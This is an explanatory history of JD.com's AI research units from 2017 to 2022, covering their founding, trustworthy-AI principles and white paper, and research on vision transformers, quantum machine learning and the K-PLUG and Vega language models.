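# JD.com's AI research before ChatRhino: JD AI Research and JD Explore Academy

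## How JD.com set up its two research units, 2017–2021

JD.com is a large Chinese online retailer that owns much of the stock it sells and runs its own deliveries. Between 2017 and 2021 it set up two AI research units. Zhou Bowen, a language-technology scientist from IBM, built JD AI Research (called the JD AI Research Institute in some sources) from 2017. JD Explore Academy (京东探索研究院, "the Academy") followed in November 2020 as an institute for long-term research, with the machine-learning researcher Tao Dacheng as its first director. Both units were operating before JD.com presented its large language model, ChatRhino, on 13 July 2023.

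JD.com's turn to technology began at the staff assembly that opened 2017, when Richard Liu, the company's founder and chief executive, said that it would focus on only three things for the next twelve years: "technology, technology and technology" (Yang, 2021, *In-Depth Report*, on JD's corporate blog). Liu wanted to turn the retail business of the first twelve years into a technology company, according to Wang's 2020 profile of Zhou on the same blog. JD.com planned to try its tools out in its own shops, warehouses and call centres and then sell them to other firms, and in November 2019 Liu told investors that he expected technical services to drive revenue and profit over the next five years, according to Chen Juan (2019), in *JD Group VP Zhou Bowen Adds Leadership of New Tech Committee*.

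According to Yang, JD.com invested more than RMB 60 billion in technological research and development between 2017 and early 2021, including nearly RMB 18 billion in 2020, and had more than 18,000 people working in R&D at the end of that year. These totals are for the whole company and don't show the budget or headcount of either research unit.

Some of the units' work concerned pretrained language models, which are neural networks that developers first train on a large body of text and then adapt to particular tasks. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as choosing the right reply to a customer.

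### Zhou Bowen builds JD AI Research

Zhou had spent almost fifteen years at IBM. In 2003 he developed a speech translation system there that ran on portable devices without a network connection. By 2017 he was chief scientist of the Watson Group, which sold AI services to businesses, and director of AI Foundations, a new core AI laboratory. Biographies at HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, and on Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* page date his move to JD.com to September 2017, while the World Economic Forum gives October. September is better supported, because Celia Chen, who interviewed Zhou for her early 2018 article *Late to the race, Chinese retailer JD.com sees artificial intelligence as central*, also gives that month.

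Zhou's title was President of Artificial Intelligence Platform and Research, which reflected that he ran research and products together from the start. He reported directly to Liu. He told Chen that AI talent was hard to find and that recruitment would be his main task for 2018.

He Xiaodong was the most important recruit for the later history of both units. He had worked at Microsoft for more than a decade, as a principal researcher in Redmond and head of its Deep Learning Technology Center. Yicai Global reported on 14 March 2018 that he had joined JD.com as executive vice president of the AI research unit, which made him Zhou's deputy, and as director of its deep learning, speech and language lab. Tao Mei (no relation to Tao Dacheng; Mei is the surname) ran the computer vision and multimedia lab.

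By June 2018 the unit had centres in Beijing and Silicon Valley and plans for others in the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe. It worked on language, speech, vision and machine learning. That month it opened a joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, under He and the engineer Shuguang Cui. The laboratory gave JD.com, which was short of researchers, a way to train its own. According to the news page of the CUHK(SZ)-JD Joint AI Lab (2018), JD.com paid for doctoral students, a professor and a company scientist jointly supervised each student, and the university awarded the degree.

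JD.com's finance arm had a separate AI laboratory. JD Finance, later renamed JD Digits, hired Bo Liefeng from Amazon in October 2017 as the lab's principal scientist. Bo had led research for Amazon Go, the shop without cashiers. His new lab was to study image recognition, speech recognition and dialogue between people and machines, so its subjects overlapped heavily with Zhou's. *Former Amazon Head AI Scientist Bo Liefeng Joins JD Finance* (Liao, 2017) treats Zhou's appointment, to JD.com's own AI platform and research, as separate from Bo's. Some 2018 press reports blur the difference by listing Bo and Zhou side by side among the scientists who had "joined JD.com".

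### NeuHub and two mergers

Zhou's first big product was NeuHub, an open platform that let developers, small firms and other JD.com departments use the company's AI without building the underlying systems. They could send it a recording or a photograph, for example, and get back a transcript or a label. JD.com announced NeuHub in Beijing on 15 April 2018. Zhou described three parts of the company's AI plan that day: NeuHub, a team for new business models, and a research institute that would work with academics on fundamental questions. He expected NeuHub to account for more than 80% of innovation ideas and projects, according to Coresight Research's *Key Takeaways from the JD.com AI Innovation Summit* (2018). Two years later, Wang said NeuHub had thousands of clients and handled over two billion queries a day, both company figures.

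Zhou's responsibilities then grew well beyond research. On 6 December 2019 JD.com merged its cloud business with its AI and Internet-of-Things operations to form JD Cloud & AI, and put him in charge of it. Four days later it made him head of a new technology committee for the whole group. In March 2020 it made JD Cloud & AI its fourth core business, alongside retail, logistics and JD Digits.

That arrangement lasted about a year. In January 2021 JD.com said it would combine its cloud and AI business with JD Digits in a new subsidiary, JD Technology. Caixin's *Finance Loses Its Luster as JD.com Merges Lending Arm With Other Units* (2021) discussed the plan in the context of tighter regulation of financial technology, which had made JD Digits's application to list in Shanghai uncertain. The new name and mix of businesses shifted attention from lending to technology. The merger reshaped JD.com's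 AI organisation, but it was probably as much a response to regulators as a decision about research.

The deal closed on 31 March 2021. JD.com transferred JD Cloud & AI and certain other assets, together worth about RMB 15.7 billion, in exchange for new shares in JD Digits, according to its stock-exchange filing, *Entry into Definitive Agreements to Spin Off JD Cloud & AI Business* (2021). Its stake rose from 36.8% to about 42%, the South China Morning Post reported in *JD Technology completes business, ownership restructuring as IPO plans remain unclear*. The deal moved the AI business Zhou had run into JD Digits, which had hired Bo for its own lab in 2017. The filing does not mention JD AI Research or the Academy by name. Zhou then led JD Technology's Foundational Technology Division, which covered AI, big data, blockchain and security, and continued to chair the technology committee.

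### The Academy

In 2020 Zhou summed up JD.com's research as "ABCDE", for AI, big data, cloud, devices and exploration. For the last of these, he was already planning a second, more speculative institute, an "exploration research institute" where scientists from around the world could work with the company. His World Economic Forum biography lists him as head of a "JD Technology Exploration Lab", which may be the same project under an early name.

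He announced the Academy on 25 November 2020 at JDDiscovery, JD.com's technology conference in Beijing. The company aimed to hire at least three leading international scientists in each of six fields within three years. China Banking News reported that Chinese state media compared the plan with Bell Labs and Google X.

Every list of the six fields includes AI, data science, quantum computing and decentralised computing, but the lists differ on the rest. Yang adds engineering and management, and "ethics and science". China Banking News leaves out engineering and management, and lists ethics and "science and the arts" separately. Synced's *JD.com Set Up JD Exploration Research Institute to Further Research* (2020) gives six areas in its headline but appears to list seven in its text, adding engineering and management, ethics, and "science and art". The most likely explanation is that a single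 sixth field joined ethics to science and the arts, and translators divided it differently.

The Academy had no director for its first months. JD.com appointed Tao Dacheng in the week of 8 to 12 March 2021, to judge by the company's weekly *Photo Gallery* (2021). Tao had published extensively in machine learning and computer vision, and his close ties to the University of Sydney were soon evident in the Academy's papers. English-language sources use director, president and dean for the same post.

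Some sources date the Academy to 2020, when Zhou announced it, and others to 2021, when work began under a director more than three months later. JD.com has used both dates. Tsinghua University's *Dacheng Tao* page calls Tao the "Inaugural Director", and He Xiaodong took over later.

### Two research agendas

JD.com asked JD AI Research to improve a business and the Academy to find "disruptive technologies" at the level of basic theory, but their work overlapped. In 2018 Zhou promised fundamental research with academics, and by 2020 he and his team had published over 130 papers. The Academy later built the Vega language models, which were close to practical use. It also published on trustworthy AI, which aims to make systems robust, explainable, fair, accountable and protective of privacy as well as accurate. Still, this division of tasks holds for most of what the units produced, and it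 is clearest in the data they used. JD AI Research could use data on JD.com's own customers and products, as it did for K-PLUG, its language model for shopping text. The Academy's vision and quantum papers mostly rely on public test sets.

The customer-service dataset JDDC is the best example of the first kind of work. For *The JDDC Corpus*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), including Zhou and He, collected 1,024,196 conversations between customers and JD.com's service staff, removed private details, and released them for research. The collection stands out for its long conversations, which average 20 turns, compared with 7 in a comparable set from the rival shopping site Taobao. In one, a customer wants to change a delivery address from Shanghai to another province, learns that this is impossible, asks how long a refund takes, and then complains about the inconvenience. To answer the complaint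 well, a program has to use a reply from several turns earlier.

Chen and colleagues also labelled every customer query with one of 289 intents, such as asking about a warranty. They used a classifier trained on 578,127 examples that service staff had labelled, and it was right 93% of the time. To give other researchers a baseline, they tried several ways of producing replies. In one, a keyword search found twenty candidate replies from past conversations, and BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, ranked them. The team had fine-tuned BERT to tell fitting replies from irrelevant ones, using real pairs of query and reply mixed with an equal number of random mismatches. A sequel, *The JDDC 2.0 Corpus* (2021), added conversations from a month of enquiries about fashion and small home appliances, each with at least one picture message.

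This research was closely related to a working product, JD.com's chatbot Jimi, which could detect frustration in a customer's message and apologise before offering a solution. According to Coresight Research, Jimi handled nine out of ten enquiries on the site during the Singles' Day sales. Zhou credited the emotion-detecting service with a 57% improvement in user satisfaction, but he didn't explain how this was measured, so the figure is best read as marketing.

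Tao Mei's computer vision lab entered a contest on analysing images of people at CVPR 2018, a leading conference in the field. It won both events in estimating body poses, one for single figures and one for groups, and came second in a third event. Mei's group also worked on programs that write captions for pictures, which could be useful to a retailer with a vast catalogue of photographs. For each word of a caption, a model weights the different parts of the image, and most models of the time did this with fairly simple comparisons between the image and the sentence so far. *X-Linear Attention Networks for Image Captioning* (2020) describes a design that also uses products of pairs of features, so that the weight on one part of the image can depend on combinations of properties as well as individual ones.

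ViTAE, the Academy's best-known vision work, addressed a weakness in vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and learn how each patch relates to every other. They handle long-range connections well, but they have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels usually belong together or that the same object can appear large or small, so they need a great many examples to learn both. Older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, have the first assumption built in and can handle the second by combining filters that cover areas of different sizes.

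In *ViTAE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined the two by running a convolutional path beside the transformer's attention in every layer and adding the results. In the early layers they used filters with different spacings to capture objects of different sizes. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, their two models reached 75.3% accuracy with 4.8 million parameters and 82.0% with 23.6 million. The larger one had about half the parameters of the big convolutional networks in the comparison. A scaled-up version with 644 million parameters reached 88.5% in *ViTAEv2* (2022), so the built-in assumptions still seemed to help at a size where one might expect data alone to be enough. Xu and Zhang, the original paper's joint first authors, were University of Sydney students on internships at the Academy, so at least in its first year the Academy relied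 on Tao's university group as well as on the star scientists it had promised to hire.

Quantum machine learning was further from anything JD.com could sell. The idea is to replace the layers of a neural network with a quantum circuit, a sequence of operations called gates, some of which have adjustable settings that an ordinary computer tunes during training. The hope is that such a circuit can learn things an ordinary network cannot. Du, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient measure for the expressivity of variational quantum algorithms*, asked how much a given circuit can express at all. They measured this by the smallest number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ that would cover every function the circuit can compute, and proved that the number is at most

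$$\left(\frac{7N_{gt}\|O\|}{\epsilon}\right)^{d^{2k}N_{gt}}$$

where $N_{gt}$ is the number of adjustable gates, $k$ the largest number of quantum units any one gate acts on, $d$ the number of levels in each unit (2 for a qubit) and $\|O\|$ the size of the quantity measured at the end. The exponent does most of the work. With qubits, it is $4N_{gt}$ if every gate acts on one qubit and $16N_{gt}$ if some act on two. More expression is not simply better, though: Du and colleagues found in simulations that circuits with more layers became harder to train and did worse on new examples than on old ones.

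Two months later, the Academy's researchers published *The dilemma of quantum neural networks* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which compared simulated quantum networks with ordinary ones. On artificial quantum data, the quantum networks reached about 92% accuracy, while an ordinary network did no better than chance on new examples. On real data, the quantum networks trailed by 10% to 20% on a small dataset about the origin of wines and by roughly 3% on handwritten digits. Qian and colleagues concluded that current quantum networks offered no benefit on real tasks.

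The group then moved from simulation to hardware, working with the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. In *Quantum circuit architecture search on a superconducting processor*, Linghu, Qian and colleagues (2022) used a program to choose the layout of a circuit for an 8-qubit chip. The program trained many candidate layouts with shared settings, ranked them and tuned the best one. The circuit's task was to sort 150 iris flowers into three species. The automatic layout reached 97.8% accuracy, against 96.7% for a conventional layout that respected how the qubits on the chip were connected. The abstract reports a rise from 31% to 98%, but the 31% comes from a layout that ignored those connections, and random guessing would get about 33% because the three species are equally common. The automatic layout's advantage grew when the team added noise to the chip. At the highest level they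 tried, it scored 95.6% and the conventional one 90.0%.

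## Principles and papers on trustworthy AI, 2019–2021

According to Yang, Zhou proposed six principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, well before the Academy existed: fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. In 2021 the Academy wrote a white paper on trustworthy AI with a government think tank, and Zhou and seven JD.com colleagues wrote a long technical survey on the subject. The Academy also had a research group for trustworthy AI.

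### Zhou's six principles

Zhou claimed less for himself than Yang did. In *Here are 3 big concerns surrounding AI* (2020), an essay for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that the international community already agreed on the six principles. This somewhat overstated the agreement, since guidelines of the time usually included privacy, which his list omits. He repeated the list at a conference in Wuzhen that November, where he called trustworthy AI the next step for the field, according to Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020).

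He divided the principles into two groups. He called robustness (coping with bad or unfamiliar inputs), reproducibility (letting others repeat a result) and explainability "massive technical challenges", and treated fairness, accountability and value alignment as matters of social responsibility.

Zhou never defined value alignment. In AI safety research, it is the technical problem of making a system pursue people's actual goals when the objective they can write down only roughly matches those goals. For example, a recommender trained to maximise clicks may learn to promote whatever people can't resist, even if neither the shop nor the customer wants that. A more capable system is better at finding ways to meet the written objective without serving those goals, so the problem can get worse as AI improves.

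Zhou seems to have meant something milder by "value alignment". In a longer version of the essay on JD's corporate blog, *Trustworthy AI* (2020), he linked value alignment and fairness to research on customer-service dialogue, where the term probably meant that a chatbot should respect ordinary social values when it talks to customers. The two senses overlap, because a chatbot that insults customers isn't doing what JD.com wants, but neither version of the essay discusses systems that pursue the wrong goals. Zhou's usage is closer to that of policy writers, such as in the World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024), which also contrasts human values, such as justice and privacy, with operational attributes such as robustness.

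Zhou wanted governments to work out regulations while companies kept innovating. He pointed out that Ford built the Model T in 1908 and that the United States took some 60 years to issue formal rules on seatbelts, yet people benefited from cars in the meantime. The comparison can equally support regulating earlier, since tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads every year by the 1960s and rules issued sooner would have saved many of them.

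### The white paper with CAICT

The Academy produced the white paper with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. They released it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, on 9 July 2021 according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET translated the white paper the following month. *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021), in China Daily, lists some of the risks the white paper covers, including insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions caused by biased data.

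The preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 call for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable. The preface names stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues, and describes the practical task as turning abstract principles into technologies and products. The white paper's framework lists five characteristics of trustworthy AI: it should be reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, designed with clearly assigned responsibility, and diverse and inclusive.

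The white paper recommends federated learning and differential privacy, among other techniques. Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. Two hospitals, for example, could train a diagnostic model together without showing each other their patient records. In a common form, a central server sends out the current model, each party uses its own data to work out how the parameters should change, and the server combines those changes into the next version.

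Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It adds random noise, so that the result would look almost the same without that person's record. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of results $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. With $\epsilon=0.1$, adding one person's record can make no result more than about 11% likelier. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

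CSET's summary describes both techniques as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. This emphasis is odd because their main purpose is to protect data. Federated learning can even create a new way to attack the system, since a dishonest participant can send the server harmful updates to the shared model.

The policy proposals include more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, as well as commercial insurance for AI. Insurance would compensate people harmed by a system and give insurers a reason to inspect it before pricing the risk. According to CSET's summary, the white paper also advises "a cautious approach" to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Academy planned to work in this area itself. The white paper's passage on AGI names quantum machine learning and super deep learning, and both are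 listed among the Academy's fields in 专知's notice for a lecture by Tao, *京东探索研究院院长陶大程:深度学习的基础与可信AI* (2021).

CAICT's later position on AGI was probably also fairly relaxed. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The newsletter's summary didn't name the think tank, but the description fits the CAICT report translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

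The policy analyst Matt Sheehan gave the fullest outside analysis of the white paper in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). He found that its five characteristics matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's definition. The white paper also has a section on foreign initiatives, from the G20's principles to projects at IBM. Sheehan saw this as a sign that debates abroad about surveillance, privacy and safety reach Chinese policymakers, though he doubted that this influence would curb the worst human rights abuses.

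Sheehan was most hopeful about testing. Public benchmarks had helped advance computer vision and language research, and he thought benchmarks for robustness or explainability might do the same. CAICT had already launched a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April 2021 and invited Chinese companies to submit products, though Sheehan expected the first tests to be crude.

### The survey and its whole-system argument

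*Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Li, Qi and colleagues, appeared in October 2021 with Zhou as corresponding author. It cites nearly 400 works and arranges them into a guide for companies that build AI. Its list of aims differs from both earlier lists. The table matches the three lists as closely as their wording allows.

| Aim | Zhou's principles, 2019 | White paper, July 2021 | Survey, October 2021 |
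|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robustness | Reliable and controllable | Robustness, generalisation |
| Openness | Explainability | Transparent and explainable | Explainability, transparency |
| Fair treatment | Fairness | Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Delineation of responsibility | Accountability |
| Privacy | None | Data protection | Privacy protection |
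| Repeatable results | Reproducibility | None | Reproducibility |
| Values | Value alignment | None | No separate principle |

Value alignment appears in the survey only as a heading in a chart of methods. One method listed there is monitoring for misuse, such as a customer using a cloud service's face recognition for unauthorised surveillance, so the concern is what people do with AI. Li and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda partly about badly specified objectives, but they cite it under robustness.

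They mainly argue that researchers concentrate on the model, while a product passes through five stages: data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management. A failure at any stage can undermine trust in the whole system. They use self-driving cars as an example often enough that one car can illustrate all five stages.

If a company collects its road images mostly on sunny days, its self-driving car may miss a pedestrian on a wet night, however good the network is. The data team therefore has to gather scenes in rain and darkness, and record where each image came from. At the design stage, engineers can train the network on deliberately disturbed images, so that small changes to what the camera sees don't alter the network's decision. During development, they can use another network to turn daylight photographs into rainy ones. This gives them new tests without new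 labelling, because the pedestrian is still in the same place. They then test the system in simulators, with the real chips and sensors, and on a test track.

On the road, the car meets inputs that nobody planned for, such as laser beams from another car's sensors. The company monitors for unusual data, lets a human driver intervene and gives the car a fallback, such as stopping. Management covers documentation, audits and the sharing of incidents. If the car hits someone, investigators can use its logs to find out why, and other manufacturers can learn from the case. These lessons should go back into the data and the design, in a continuous cycle that Li and colleagues call TrustAIOps.

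The argument is sound as a warning to companies that test a model only once. It is less convincing as a claim that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest stage, because several of the safeguards exist to catch failures at other stages. For example, a car that stops when its cameras disagree can stay safe despite a gap in its training data. Companies need to know which failures have no backup, and they can't learn that from a checklist of methods for every stage.

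Li and colleagues also warn that a company can't improve each aim separately and add up the results, since the aims can conflict. Robustness against accuracy is a well-studied case. An attacker can fool an image classifier with small, carefully chosen changes; in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), CAICT's Wang Yuntao mentions a reported case in which specially made glasses unlocked 19 phones through their face recognition. The usual defence is adversarial training, which looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the error low even under the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input $x$:

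$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the network's answer for the altered input, $y$ the right answer, $L$ the size of the error and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. One explanation for why adversarial training can lower accuracy is that some useful clues are very easy to disturb. For example, an object's shape might give the right answer 95% of the time, and many faint clues in its texture might raise this to 99%. If an attacker can reverse the faint clues, a robust network has to ignore them and settle for 95%. Li and colleagues report studies in which adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary test images, but they also cite evidence that robustness to small changes can help a model with new examples. They say researchers don't yet understand the relationship between robustness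 and accuracy well.

Even within a single aim, such as fairness, standards can conflict. Li and colleagues describe three standards for fairness in hiring. Independence requires equal hiring rates for men and women. Separation requires equal hiring rates for qualified men and women, and for unqualified men and women. Sufficiency requires that the same share of men and women be qualified among those hired, and likewise among those rejected. If 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a company that hires exactly the qualified ones meets separation and sufficiency but violates independence. A lottery would meet independence and separation but ignore qualifications. Anyone who promises "fairness", as Zhou did, therefore still has to specify which standard they mean.

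### The Academy's Trustworthy AI group

The Academy's own group had a more theoretical agenda. An undated advertisement, JD Explore Academy's *Research Scientist*, lists the group's subjects as deep learning theory and explainability, privacy in machine learning, AI ethics, and "AI + X", which usually means applying AI to other fields. Applicants needed at least two papers as leading author in top conferences or journals and an excellent background in either mathematics or programming, but they did not need experience with products. The contact was Fengxiang He.

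Tao's lecture in September 2021 took up a problem from the theory side of this agenda. A trustworthy model should work on cases it has never seen, and classical theory tries to guarantee this with bounds of roughly the form

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ a constant and $d$ a measure of how flexible the model is. For neural networks $d$ tends to grow with the number of parameters. The Academy's largest ViTAE model had about 500 times as many parameters as ImageNet has training images. If $d$ is about as large as the number of parameters, the square root alone comes to more than 20. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, although the model in fact classified most test images correctly. Tao's notice makes the same point, that measures tied to network size fail for very large models, and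 it promises recent work on why deep learning succeeds all the same. An answer would be valuable for safety, but it would still be some way from a safeguard that JD.com could install in a product.

JD AI Research had done more practical work on attacks. Its papers at the AAAI conference in January 2019 included AutoZOOM, a "black-box" attack on neural networks, according to JD Tech's *JD AI Presents Eight Papers at AAAI 2019* (2019). In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model, so they query it repeatedly and use its answers to work out which changes to an input will fool it. Outsiders attacking a commercial service usually have the same limited access, so such attacks are a realistic test of robustness.

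### Evidence of adoption

JD.com said it was putting the principles into practice. On the corporate blog in 2020, Zhou cited the general aim of robust and reproducible research and gave two specific examples: fairness and value alignment in customer-service dialogue, and explainability and accountability in "Visual IoT", the company's work on connected devices that use image recognition. He offered no tests or figures for either example. A year later he told Yang that trustworthy AI would guide how JD.com designed, deployed and maintained its technology for the next ten years. Neither account mentions a product that the company changed, delayed or withdrew because of the principles.

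JD Tech's *JD.com Announces 2021 Technology Achievements* lists 260 "breakthroughs", including advances in trustworthy AI, and more than 220 papers. A company's count of its own breakthroughs is weak evidence that its systems treat people well. Better evidence would come from testing, for example, whether a voice assistant understands customers with rare accents as well as everyone else, and publishing the results from before and after a fix. Li and colleagues use the example of rare accents to show that a dataset can mirror the population and still produce an unfair system.

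The white paper's later history in policy is clearer. CAICT returned to trustworthiness in its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*. An entry in the OECD's database of national policies, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), lists the 2021 document as active but non-binding, under the industry ministry. This shows that the government found the subject useful, but not that the Academy's contribution shaped any rule, because CAICT was already running its evaluation programme before the white paper came out.

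Most of the methods in this work were for systems that classify, rank or recommend, the kinds a retailer used most. Li and colleagues discussed large pretrained models only briefly, but they identified problems that became much more important later. Outsiders could hardly afford to reproduce such models, some models had repeated private details such as addresses from their training text, and systems adapted from them could inherit their biases. Companies that adapted a model usually had no way to audit how the original developer had chosen the data, which is the first of the five stages that Li and colleagues advised them to check.

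## The language models K-PLUG and Vega, 2021–2022

JD AI Research published K-PLUG, a small Chinese model for shopping text, in April 2021. The Academy followed with two much larger English models, Vega v1 in January 2022 and Vega v2 in October 2022. Each took first place on a public leaderboard. He Xiaodong later said that JD.com had begun developing language models in 2020, according to the Hong Kong financial news site Finet.

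### Encoders, decoders and leaderboards

All three models are transformers, like the vision models described earlier, but they process tokens (words, parts of words or single Chinese characters) instead of image patches. An encoder reads a whole text at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. Developers adapt an encoder-only model, such as BERT, by adding a small classifier that uses these numbers to decide, for example, whether a review is favourable. An encoder-decoder model also has a decoder, which writes a new text one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. K-PLUG is an encoder-decoder model, so it can write a product summary. The two Vega models are encoder-only, so they can analyse a text but can't write one of any length.

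The standard way to train an encoder is masked language modelling. The developer hides about 15% of the tokens, and the model has to predict them from the rest. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text with gaps and $M$ the set of hidden positions, training tries to reduce

$$L=-\sum_{m\in M}\log P(x_m\mid\tilde{x})$$

If the model gave a hidden word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.7 to this loss. If it gave the word a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6. The correct answers are the hidden words themselves, so nobody has to label the text.

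*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tests for comparing such models. A model has to judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Developers upload their model's answers to a website, which scores them and ranks the models by their average score. One test, WNLI, is about what pronouns refer to. If a text says that Mark told Pete lies, that Pete put them in his book, and that "he" should have been more truthful, a reader knows that "he" is Mark, but the grammar also allows Pete. WNLI has only 146 test items, so each answer is worth about 0.7 points on that test.

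By July 2019 the best model scored 88.4 on GLUE, ahead of the 87.1 estimated for people without special training. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and assembled eight harder tests, on which people averaged 89.8. In one test, a model reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and has to choose whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass had been cut.

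### K-PLUG

General models learn little of what a shop most needs to know, such as which words in a description name a material. To teach a model this, Xu, Li and colleagues, including Zhou and He Xiaodong, collected 25 million product descriptions from JD.com for *K-PLUG* (2021). The descriptions spanned 40 product categories and contained about 10 billion Chinese characters. An average description covered almost eleven aspects of a product, each with a short summary. JD.com and its sellers also supplied lists of attributes and selling points. The summaries and lists gave the team ready-made answers for training.

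Xu and colleagues illustrate the five training objectives with the description of a refrigerator. One passage covers an air outlet that reduces water loss, and the next covers fast cooling from an inverter compressor and a copper-aluminium condenser. The first objective is to fill in single hidden words, as in ordinary masked language modelling, except that the team preferred to hide informative words such as "inverter" over words like "with". The second is to reconstruct a whole missing passage, 30% of the text, which trains the decoder. The third is to mark the boundary between the passages on water loss and cooling, and the fourth is to pick "refrigerator" from the 40 categories. The fifth is to generate the summary "crisper drawer with vent window" from the passage about the air outlet. Training minimised the sum of the five losses.

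The team also trained two comparison models of the same design, C-PLUG on general Chinese text and E-PLUG on the shopping descriptions, using only the ordinary versions of the two masking exercises. Comparing these two models shows the effect of the shopping data, and comparing E-PLUG with K-PLUG shows the effect of the new objectives.

| Test | C-PLUG | E-PLUG | K-PLUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting product attributes (F1) | 93.02 | 93.20 | 95.97 |
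| Summaries, home appliances (ROUGE-1) | 32.75 | 33.11 | 33.56 |
| Summaries, clothing (ROUGE-1) | 31.73 | 32.61 | 33.00 |
| Summaries, cases and bags (ROUGE-1) | 32.04 | 32.37 | 33.87 |
| Writing replies to JD.com customers (BLEU) | 16.75 | 17.12 | 17.80 |
| Picking the right reply out of ten (%) | 62.7 | 65.8 | 73.5 |

F1 combines how many of the attributes the model marks are correct with how many of the real attributes it finds. ROUGE-1 and BLEU measure how much the model's text overlaps with human-written text.

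On attribute extraction, the shopping data added only 0.18 points to the F1 score, while the objectives added 2.77. In one example, E-PLUG labeled "ankle boots" as heel height, while K-PLUG correctly labeled it as shaft height. The objectives also made more difference than the data on both dialogue tests, but less on clothing summaries. Some of their benefit probably came from extra information, since K-PLUG was trained to produce the categories and summaries and E-PLUG was not. The objectives' effects also seem to overlap. When the team removed the objectives one at a time, the F1 score fell by between 0.08 and 0.49 points, and these losses add up to less than half of the 2.77.

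The gap was bigger between BERT and C-PLUG, which was trained on general text rather than e-commerce text. On attribute extraction, C-PLUG scored 93.02 and BERT 83.12. Xu and colleagues credit C-PLUG's training in restoring whole passages. However, they took BERT's score from an earlier paper, so differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the gap.

Human judges saw more modest improvements in K-PLUG's writing. Three annotators compared 100 of its summaries with E-PLUG's. They preferred K-PLUG in 25% of cases and E-PLUG in 7% for describing the right kind of product, and called the rest ties. Judges preferred K-PLUG's customer-service replies for relevance in 29% of cases and E-PLUG's in 21%. K-PLUG's summaries received about the same automatic scores as those of an earlier system that used product photographs as well as text, which suggests that the photographs contained useful information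 that the text did not.

### Vega v1

The Academy built Vega v1 to compete on the GLUE leaderboard. It chose an encoder-only design because such models dominated GLUE, and gave the model 1.3 billion parameters. The team included student interns from Wuhan University and Beihang University. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained the model on 161 gigabytes of English text from Wikipedia, books, news and other web pages.

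They thought masked language modelling was wasteful because the model has to choose each hidden word from its entire vocabulary and learns directly from only about 15% of the positions. Instead, they shuffled 10% of the tokens in each sentence, replaced another 5% with random ones, and trained the model to label every token as shuffled, replaced or untouched. Choosing among three labels takes much less computation than choosing among tens of thousands of words, and the model learns directly from every token.

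After a million training steps, the team added a second exercise for 100,000 more. Encoders tend to give very different sentences similar numerical summaries, which makes the sentences hard to tell apart. Contrastive training corrects this by pulling the summaries of matching sentences together and pushing others apart. Here each sentence's match was its own corrupted copy. A common form of the loss for sentence $i$ is

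$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_i^*)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j^*)/\tau}}$$

where $h_i$ is the summary of the sentence, $h_i^*$ that of its corrupted copy, $\mathrm{sim}$ their similarity and $\tau$ a constant. The loss is low when the sentence is much more similar to its own copy than to the copies of other sentences in the same batch. The exercise requires two passes through the model for every sentence, which is why the team saved it for the end.

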